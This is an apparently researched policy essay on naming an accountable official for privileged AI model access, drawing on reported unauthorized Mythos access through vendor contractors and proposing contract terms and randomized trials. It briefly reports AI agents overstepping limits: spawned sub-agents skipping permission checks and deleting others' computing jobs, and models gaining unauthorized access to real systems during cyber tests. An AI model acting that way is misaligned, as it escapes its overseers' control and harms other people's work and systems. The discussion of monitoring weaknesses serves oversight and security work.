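Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. They had been using it regularly since the day Anthropic announced that it would let a limited number of companies test it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), Bloomberg's source was an unnamed person who supported the account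 with screenshots and a live demonstration. The person said that the group had not used the model for cybersecurity.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. Anthropic's vendors help it develop models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, so the reported access came through a supplier rather than a customer in its release program.

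Anthropic's regular report on the risks from its models, published in August, appears to give the outcome of the investigation. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic received an outside tip in April, then confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a software flaw to use models outside their assigned work. Workers at these vendors help train models by rating their answers. For about two weeks, the contractors had access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology.

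Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and said that nobody had taken the model itself or reached customer data. It reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low. The commentator thezvi agreed in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the contractors were unlikely to have worked on biological weapons, but was more worried that somebody had used the model's answers to train a rival model.

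The August report could describe a separate incident, since these accounts of it don't mention the online forum. But the month, the model and the route through a vendor all match, and the two weeks are consistent with a group that began using the model earlier in April.

Anthropic's delay in discovering the problem prolonged the exposure far more than its response time did. The exposure lasted two weeks, or 336 hours, so even an instant response would have shortened it by less than half a percent. Discovering the problem a week earlier would have halved it.

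An official at the vendor might have found out earlier if Anthropic had sent her a weekly list of the models each contractor had used, which Anthropic's records probably showed. She could have known which models each contractor was assigned to, so by comparing the two she might have spotted an unreleased model in the first week. Without the list, she would probably have noticed nothing, because the contractors had legitimate jobs and good reason to hide what else they were doing. She could also have given staff a safe way to report a colleague, which might have brought the tip sooner.

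The named official could have done more about hiring. Anthropic had left its vendors to vet roughly 50,000 people who worked on its feedback platforms, and The Next Web reports that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat models. But better checks might not have kept these contractors out. If Bloomberg's source was right about how the group used the model, they were probably acting out of curiosity, which a background check won't detect.

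Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that "access controls are a policy, not an architecture and policies fail". This implies that better software would have helped more than any official, and it probably would have. But by Anthropic's account the software also had a flaw, and an official who compared assignments with actual use could have caught what the software failed to block.

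David Lindner, the security chief of another company, thought a leak was nearly inevitable. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes his estimate that thousands of people at the 40 or so approved companies probably had access. Suppose there were 3,000 of them, each with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of letting an outsider in. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. But the outsiders came in through a vendor, so even a perfect official at every approved company would not have kept them out.

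Reporters didn't say whether the vendors had named anyone accountable for safety, so the incident is not evidence that naming an official fails. But it shows that an official at one organization can do little about access through another.

The drug company could have the same problem if it pays an outside laboratory to do some of its chemistry. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Overview* limited that program to approved internal users and told customers to keep it in a workspace used by nobody else. An official can enforce a rule like this by refusing accounts to the outside laboratory and checking the user list for unfamiliar addresses. But she can't easily tell when one of her own chemists is passing on the laboratory's questions. She would probably reduce the risk from contractors mainly by keeping them off the system, because she is unlikely to be able to monitor them once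 they have access.

### Other ways access can go wrong

#### A vetted user who turns to misuse

Suppose one of the forty chemists decides to make something dangerous. He has a valid account and his job involves asking chemistry questions all day, so each request may look normal. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security commentary, explains that the steps towards a biological weapon or a large cyberattack may look harmful only when someone views them together over time.

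The official can't read everything, so she will depend on automated warnings, most of which will be false. Suppose the chemists have 20,000 conversations with the model in a month, and one is dangerous. If the software catches 90% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones, it will produce about 100 false alarms and an average of 0.9 real ones. Because fewer than one warning in a hundred will be real, she may assume by the third month that all of them are false.

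Anthropic's staff sometimes dismissed valid warnings about flawed training exercises as false alarms, which kept the exercises in use longer, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). When Anthropic monitored AI use inside the company, a second round of automatic filtering cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real alarms, as thezvi points out.

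An official can do some things that software can't, such as asking a chemist about his work or taking a worried colleague seriously. That would plausibly reduce the risk of misuse a little, but the size of that risk is unknown. A threat intelligence report by Anthropic (2026) described the most notable misuse the company had found between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case involved its Fable or Mythos models, and that was an illicit attempt to copy a model's abilities. This may be because vetted users seldom misuse such models, or because those who do hide it well.

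#### Stolen and shared credentials

An official has a better chance of preventing trouble with credentials, because much of the work is routine. If each of the forty accounts has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of losing at least one is about 33%, and closing the six that nobody needs cuts it to 29%. The benefit may be larger, because the owner of an unused account won't notice a stranger using it.

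The official can also reduce account sharing by finding out why it happens and fixing the cause. A new chemist who has to wait three weeks for an account will probably borrow one, so cutting the wait to a day may prevent more sharing than reminding everybody of the rules.

Theft is harder for her to detect. Anthropic says stolen customer credentials are difficult to spot without monitoring how people use the model. According to ai.rud.is, some attackers have used a customer's own account or key to attack that customer, and Anthropic caught several of them only by looking across many requests. The developer will often see the first sign of theft, but the official can call the chemist and ask whether he was working at three in the morning. She would plausibly lower this risk more than any other, if the developer calls her and she can close the account herself.

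#### Careless handling of answers

The model gives a chemist a detailed method for making a toxic compound he needs for a legitimate test. He pastes the method into a presentation, and a colleague emails the presentation to a supplier. The developer has a record of the answer but can't see the presentation. The official could trace the email if her company keeps track of sensitive documents. Neither the developer nor the official would know if the supplier passed the presentation on.

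Drug companies already restrict documents to protect trade secrets, and the official can apply the same rules to the model's answers. Choosing which answers to restrict is hard. If she restricts everything, chemists will soon find ways around the rules, and if she lets them decide, they may not recognize a dangerous answer because it looks like their normal work. Still, she would plausibly reduce the risk from dangerous answers, and the developer can do very little about that risk once an answer has left the model.

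#### AI agents that act faster than anyone can review

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running programs or visiting websites. If each of the forty chemists has one agent that takes an action every five seconds, the agents together take 28,800 actions an hour. An official who checks one action a minute will see about 0.2% of them.

In late July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. According to ai.rud.is, agents acted against real targets on the internet in ten of the runs. The testers had switched off the usual safeguards and deliberately given the models internet access.

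An Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not monitor gave an agent an open-ended task, and the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks. Anthropic found out because one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent deleted other people's jobs by mistake, but can't confirm this because it has no record of what happened.

To stop an agent mid-task, a company needs software that acts as quickly as the agent. Anthropic has since built a tool for its test environments that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. An official can do more before the task starts, when someone decides what the agent may access. At the drug company, she could ban agents that skip permission checks and keep all agents out of the system for ordering chemicals.

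These decisions matter more with privileged AI access, because models such as Claude Mythos 5 run without some of the usual safeguards. At the end of August 2026, Anthropic had asked outside testers to follow a set of safety practices but was still developing similar ones for its Mythos 5 partners. An official could plausibly prevent some accidents by setting limits in advance, but very few by monitoring.

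### Compared with a chief executive and a laboratory official

| | Certified accounts | Pathogen laboratory | AI access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The chief executive runs the company | The rules require authority to act for the laboratory, though some leaders withhold it | Whatever the employer chooses to give |
| Information | Reports from staff, internal controls and auditors | Rooms, inventories and records that the official can inspect in person | A list of users, plus their requests if the company keeps them and lets her read them |
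| Outside inspection | Auditors every year, and the SEC | Federal inspectors, with a full review usually every three years | No public inspectorate, but the developer can monitor use and ask for documents |
| Personal penalty | Up to 20 years in prison for a wilfully false certificate, though convictions are rare | No separate penalty for doing the job badly | None in OpenAI's program terms |
| Clear standard | Detailed accounting rules, with room for judgement | Detailed regulations, which inspectors sometimes apply inconsistently | A few sentences in a contract |

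The AI official, the head of research security, has the weakest position in almost every row of the table. A laboratory official can cite a federal regulation to a manager who won't pay for a new lock, but the head of research security can cite only her employer's contract with the developer.

AI programs can impose sanctions much faster than the regulators of select agents. After Texas A&M failed to report infections in 2006, more than a year passed before the CDC stopped the university's work with select agents. OpenAI can suspend a customer as soon as it suspects a problem. It can also tighten its biology terms by posting a new version online with reasonable notice, whereas a regulator may need years to change a rule.

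The threat of losing access helps an official argue with her own managers. If the vice president wants to keep an account open against her advice, she can tell him that the whole company may lose the model because of it. This works only if he believes the developer would suspend a large drug company and risk losing its business to a competitor. But quick sanctions can discourage honest reporting, because an official who reports a shared login could see all forty chemists lose access the next day.

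### Whether the developer's logs make the official easier to check

Supporters of naming an official have a good reply to the lack of inspectors, which is that an AI developer may be able to check a customer remotely. Checking a laboratory official's inventory requires someone to visit and count vials. But if an AI customer's head of research security reports that she closed six accounts on March 3, the developer can see whether any of them sent a request on March 4. It could do this every week for every customer with little effort, and she couldn't hide problems by fixing them just before a check.

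This reply is convincing for routine controls. The developer can check whether accounts are closed, whether customers replace their keys, and whether an agent has kept running after its owner left, if the developer knows when the owner left. But it can't tell from the logs who was really typing, what happened to the answers, or whether the official thought carefully about who needed access.

Someone also has to review the logs. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The earliest happened in April, but Anthropic didn't begin the review that found them until July 23. Before that, it had generally run automated checks on only a sample of the transcripts from such tests. The review covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out some others, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident,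 from January.

Sometimes the developer's software doesn't record what a reviewer would need. For 11 months, until April 2026, a setting switched off Anthropic's biological filters for the people working on its feedback platforms and also stopped the software from recording suspicious exchanges. Anthropic still had the transcripts, so staff could search them later, and The Next Web reports that they found no clearly concerning misuse in those they read. Keeping the transcripts made up for much of the mistake, but only after nearly a year.

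Outsiders have no routine way to check the developer either. In a follow-up letter, the office of Casar, a member of Congress, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered questions about the tests, including which period and models its search had covered. A federal inspector can ask for a pathogen laboratory's records during a visit, but a member of Congress may have to send another letter to get missing information from a developer.

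In their reply, the supporters also assume that the developer holds the logs. If the drug company keeps them in its own cloud storage and receives the warnings itself, the developer may have to ask the head of research security whether she acted on them. She would then be reporting on her own work, like the laboratory officials who inspected their own programs.

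## Terms that would give the official real authority, and a trial that would show whether it works

OpenAI's biology addendum makes the drug company name a lead but doesn't give her the power to remove users. A few more paragraphs in the contract could give her that power, but deciding what they should require is harder because researchers don't seem to have compared different versions of the job. The arguments for each term rest mostly on what happened at banks, pathogen laboratories and listed companies.

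### Who should hold the post

A senior executive can find money for better software and win an argument with a laboratory head, but she probably has many other responsibilities and may never have used the model. The head of research security knows the chemists and has time to read the logs, but a vice president can overrule her.

The company could let the specialist decide who has access and hold a named executive responsible for giving her enough time, money and authority. Each could then blame the other, so the company would need to write down who is responsible for each decision, as UK banks do for their senior managers. Neither should earn a bonus that depends on how much the chemists use the model.

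Having a single official makes it clear whom to call, but she will sometimes be away. An alternate can cover for her only if he has the same passwords and powers. At one pathogen laboratory, the alternate couldn't open the safety plans. Only one of them should be in charge on any given day, and the developer should know which. The company could test the arrangement by having the alternate do the job for a week each year while the official is in the building to answer questions.

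### What the official should be able to do

The official's most valuable power is probably the ability to suspend a user immediately, without a manager's permission. A chemist suspended by mistake loses a day or two of work, while waiting for permission may give someone with a stolen password a whole weekend of access.

The vice president could still restore the account, but only after writing down his reasons and sending a copy to the developer. This wouldn't stop a determined manager, but it would make him responsible for the decision. The official should also face a check, because she would be blamed for misuse, while too much caution would mainly delay the chemists' work. A second person could review every suspension within five working days.

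She and the developer also need a direct line to each other. The developer would send her a weekly list of active accounts and keys and call her about suspicious use, or call the alternate if the suspicion concerned her. She could report a problem without waiting for the legal department. Company lawyers would object, since a hasty report might reveal trade secrets or admit a breach of contract. One compromise is to let her immediately report the account, the time and the general nature of the problem, and have the lawyers review the details before she sends them.

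The official will not use the reporting line if a report could get the whole company suspended. The developer should therefore promise not to suspend the company over a routine fault, such as a shared login, that the official reports promptly and fixes.

#### Protection from retaliation

California law offers a useful model for protecting the official's job. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) bars companies that develop the most powerful models from punishing employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report certain dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. Larger developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly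 updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. A director accused in a report doesn't receive it.

These provisions wouldn't protect the head of research security, because she works for a customer and her concerns would usually be too small. The law protects reports of violations and reports of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Six open accounts fall far below that threshold. General employment law might still give her some protection.

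A developer could write similar protection into its contract with a company and apply it to ordinary safety reports. If the company broke its promise, the developer could end its access but couldn't give the official her job back. The developer could at least require the company to announce any change of official within a week, and ask to speak to the departing official. A company that expects this conversation has a reason not to fire her for being difficult.

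### Statements and audits

Each quarter, the official could give the developer a list of everyone who left the company or changed projects, with the date of each move and the date their account closed. She would attach the records from the personnel and account systems and describe any failures she knew about. The developer could check the list against those records, whereas a statement that "access controls are appropriate" gives it nothing to check. The attachments probably matter more than the signature, because there is little evidence that signing alone makes people careful.

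Even a detailed statement is the official's account of her own work, so an outside auditor could check it by comparing the full list of people who have left the company with its user accounts, and by spot-checking why some current users still need the model. The auditor should also interview the official without her boss in the room, and ask when she last suspended someone and what happened next.

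If the drug company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. It would be better for the developer to hire the auditor, though the developer also wants to keep the drug company as a customer. Managers may also use a good audit to deflect blame, as some companies apparently did after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The auditor should therefore report what it tested and found, without awarding a certificate that the company could cite in its defense at the next investigation.

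### Small laboratories and reluctant candidates

Much of the work takes the same time however few people use the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that training, statements and audits take 40 hours a year, plus half an hour for each user. The drug company would spend 60 hours a year on its forty users, or 1.5 hours each. A university laboratory with four users would spend 42 hours, or 10.5 hours each.

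In that laboratory the professor might be the official, the manager and the heaviest user, so she would mostly be checking herself. The university could instead appoint one official for twenty laboratories. That official would know less about each project but would be more independent, and the laboratories could share the fixed cost. The select agent program doesn't allow this, but its officials have to respond to spills in person, while this official could close an account from anywhere.

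A developer could also excuse small laboratories from audits and check their few accounts itself. It should still require them to report misuse and close accounts promptly, since someone in a group of four can ask the model the same dangerous question as someone in a group of forty.

Published warnings about cost mostly concern the organizations that build or host AI tools. In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, Rivera (2025) argued that running controlled access would be prohibitively expensive for the academic groups that commonly develop such tools. That is a reason to help small developers, but it doesn't show what an accountable official would cost a customer.

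Good candidates might also refuse the job. UK banks mostly didn't find senior posts hard to fill, but bank executives are paid for the risk. A drug company could easily give its head of research security a new title without a raise. Candidates may also be put off by the case of SolarWinds' security chief, whom the SEC sued in 2023 over the company's security disclosures, though it later dropped the case.

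The company could make the post more attractive by limiting the official's responsibility to things she controls and letting her give up the role without losing her job. It could also pay her legal costs if she acted in good faith. Paying legal costs weakens her incentive to take care, but much less than paying her penalties would, because she still has something to lose if she lies. If several qualified people turn the post down because it has no authority, the company learns about that problem before an accident.

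### Two proposals that rely on institutions

Two proposals from early 2026 would have institutions help decide who can use powerful biological AI tools, but neither calls for a named official.

The first comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts tools into four levels of risk. Anyone could use the safest tools. For riskier ones, the host would check the user's identity, links to the scientific community and reasons for wanting access. The checks would be stricter for people who download a whole model than for those who use it on the host's servers, where the host can monitor them and keep its safeguards in place.

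For each download of the riskiest tools, the host would verify the specific project they will be used for. It might look at grant documents, check that the institution supports or oversees the work, or contact a second person there who knows the plans. That person would have no continuing duty to watch the project and no power to stop it.

When an order resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, companies that make synthetic DNA often request signed approval from the biosafety officer at the customer's institution, according to Carter and Butchello. If the company won't ship without the signature, the officer can stop the order by not signing.

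An AI developer could copy this by keeping each chemist's account closed until the official approves it, and closing it after 90 days unless she renews it. The drug company's six unneeded accounts would then expire even if she forgot about them. She might still renew all forty with one click, so the form should require a description of what each person is working on. This seems better than giving a named official a general duty to oversee access, because no account could be opened or renewed without her decision.

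In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose a system based on the rules that make banks verify their customers. A researcher would apply for access through a university or company, which would confirm her identity and purpose and vouch for her. The host would screen the model's output and watch for behaviour that doesn't fit her stated research. A person would have to review the case before the host suspended anyone.

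In this scheme the institution "functions as the compliance officer". Feldman and colleagues cite the select agent program as a precedent and mention that its laboratories must designate responsible officials, but they don't ask institutions to do the same for AI. A university could therefore let anyone who opens the email do the vouching, whether or not that person is an experienced biosafety officer.

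Institutions that repeatedly vouch for the wrong people could lose access altogether. Hosts would also share lists of the people and institutions they had excluded, so that a banned customer couldn't move to a competitor. Sharing these lists would make the threat of suspension more believable, but it would also make honest reporting riskier, because a small laboratory that reported its own mistake could lose every tool it uses. The proposal leaves appeals to each host.

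Neither proposal has been tested in a trial. NTI based its proposal on interviews, a workshop, and case studies of six organizations that had implemented or considered controlled access, so it is a good guide to what hosts find practical but not to what prevents misuse.

### What laws require, and what a contract can do

New York nearly required AI developers to name a responsible official, then dropped the idea. The RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, would have required large developers to "Designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance", according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). An amendment replaced that text in March 2026. The new version, published by the New York State Legislature, requires "internal governance practices" and the names of three contacts. The main contact must receive inquiries from the government, a much smaller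 job than ensuring compliance.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The company pays the penalties. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so there are no results yet, but EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that developers could already register.

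California's SB 53 doesn't require a named official either. It makes developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A year after it passed, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) described the law as a way of producing evidence for later policies, and urged California to strengthen its ability to evaluate models.

Illinois has gone furthest. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that the governor signed a law on July 6 requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. From 2028, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the auditor must assess the developer's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who put its safety framework into practice. The word "empowerment" gives the auditor a reason to ask whether these people can stop anything. But the law doesn't define the internal controls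 that the auditor must assess, so a lenient auditor might accept an organization chart as evidence of empowerment.

All three state laws cover companies that develop AI, so none would help the head of research security. The European Union's AI Act covers organizations that use AI, and requires those using a high-risk system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That is close to what an accountable official needs, but drug discovery is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring and credit scoring.

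A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires each US government agency to have a chief AI officer. The officer has real authority to waive safeguards for high-impact AI, but must justify each waiver in writing and keep track of it. The officer's job also includes promoting the use of AI, much as the banks' chief risk officers came to promote derivatives.

UK financial regulators expect existing senior managers to answer for AI in the parts of the business they run, and have not created a separate post for it. This arrangement avoids making a specialist responsible for decisions she can't control, but makes it less clear who answers for a model that several departments share. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain what it expects of senior managers when AI causes harm.

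Nobody seems to have tested whether any of these rules made the use of AI safer. Most are too new to test, and each applies to everyone it covers at the same time, which leaves no comparison group among them.

Contracts are easier to experiment with than laws because a developer can give different customers different terms and change them within months. A law better protects an official from her employer, and it stops customers from choosing whichever developer requires the least of them. It would make sense to test the role through contracts first, then legislate for the parts that work.

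### How to test the requirement

The developer would randomly split the organizations it has already approved into two groups. One group would keep the existing terms. The other would also have to name an official and an alternate with the powers described above, send quarterly statements and accept audits. The developer would continue to block dangerous requests and monitor use in both groups, so neither would lose an existing safeguard.

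Random assignment matters because customers who volunteer are probably careful already, as with voluntary certificates. The analysis should also count each customer in its assigned group, even if it leaves the post vacant. Otherwise the trial would measure the requirement's effect only on customers that take it seriously, when the developer needs to know the effect of imposing it on everyone.

A good measure is whether organizations promptly close the accounts of people who leave. At the end of the year, an auditor who doesn't know which group an organization is in would randomly pick one person who left and check whether their account was closed within 24 hours. The auditor must use the same types of records for both groups. If the trial relied on the officials' own statements, their group could look better just because it kept better files. The auditor should also check a few other controls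 without announcing them in advance, or organizations may perfect the one they expect and neglect the rest.

Suppose 60% of organizations would pass under the existing terms, and the developer hopes the official would raise this to 80%. Researchers usually choose a 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. They also usually want 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The number of organizations each group needs is then roughly

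n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for 5% significance and 80% power. Here this comes to 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.16) ÷ 0.04, or about 80 organizations per group.

| Outcome (invented rates) | Existing terms | With an official | Organizations per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt removal of a leaver | 60% | 80% | About 80 |
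| Prompt removal, smaller improvement | 60% | 70% | About 350 |
| Misuse in a year | 2% | 1% | About 2,300 |
| Misuse in a year, if it is rarer | 0.2% | 0.1% | About 23,500 |

A trial with 160 organizations is realistic for a large program but not for the most exclusive ones. For example, about 40 companies had access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. With 20 in each group, a trial could reliably detect only a very large improvement, from 60% to about 94%.

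Checking more leavers at each organization would help, though less than it might seem, because a company that forgets one leaver will probably forget the next. If the auditor checked five at each organization, and results within an organization had a correlation of 0.3, about 35 organizations per group would be enough. But small laboratories may go a whole year without anyone leaving, so the results would mostly reflect larger customers.

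Some organizations in the comparison group may also appoint officials. If a quarter of them did so and got the full benefit, the group's pass rate would rise to 65%, and the trial would need about 135 organizations per group. OpenAI's biology customers have already had to name a functional lead, so for them the trial would compare leads with guaranteed powers to leads without them.

#### Staggering the start

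If the developer wants every customer to have an official eventually, it can randomize when each customer starts. One-third might begin in January, another third in May and the rest in September. Researchers would compare organizations that had started with those still waiting during the same months. If they only compared organizations before and after starting, and a software update in June improved everyone's controls, they would wrongly attribute that improvement to the officials.

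This is easier to defend to customers because they all end up with the same terms, but there is no comparison group left once the last group starts. That is a serious drawback if the effect fades, as the fall in manipulated accruals after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act seems to have done. A developer that can wait should keep a comparison group for at least two years.

#### Separating the official from the checks

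If the full package improves compliance, the audits alone could be responsible. Testing this would take a trial with four groups: existing terms, a named official without audits, audits without a named official, and both.

Suppose the pass rates were 60% with neither an official nor audits, 60% with an official alone, 70% with audits alone and 90% with both. The official would have added nothing without audits but 20 points with them, as the third view predicts. Reliably detecting that difference would take about 150 organizations in each group, or 600 in all. Perhaps few developers have that many suitable customers, but several could run the trial together. If they can run only two groups, they should compare audits alone with audits plus an official, to see whether the official is worth adding to audits they may want anyway.

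The trial should also measure how much the official delays or blocks harmless work, since a control that improves only because nobody can get access has achieved little. Researchers could record how long a new chemist waits for an account and how often the official blocks work that a later review finds harmless.

### Why a trial can hardly measure harm

Researchers can learn about misuse in a trial only from the organizations where it happens. With 2,300 organizations per group and the rates in the table, they would expect about 46 cases under the existing terms and 23 with an official, which is enough to tell the groups apart. With 80 per group, they would expect only 1.6 and 0.8 cases, and there would be a 20% chance of no cases under the existing terms, in which case the official could not appear to help.

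Extending the trial to ten years would provide roughly the same number of cases with about 230 organizations per group, but the models would change so much in that time that the result would describe an outdated version of the official's job.

Even a large enough trial would count only discovered misuse. Suppose the official halves the share of organizations with misuse from 2% to 1% but raises the share of misuse detected from 25% to 80%. Recorded misuse would rise from 0.5% of organizations to 0.8%, so officials would appear to increase misuse. Measuring whether leavers' access is removed promptly avoids this problem, because the auditor can check every leaver in the sample whether or not the official noticed anything.

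The cases also differ widely in severity. A chemist who lets a friend try the model and one who uses it to make a weapon would each count as one case of misuse, but preventing the second could matter more than everything else in the trial. Weapon-making is too rare for any trial to measure.

Researchers could still estimate some of the benefit indirectly. If the trial showed that officials close six extra accounts at a typical company with forty users, researchers could multiply six by the yearly chance that someone steals an unused account. Developers could supply a real figure for that chance because they investigate stolen accounts across all their customers.
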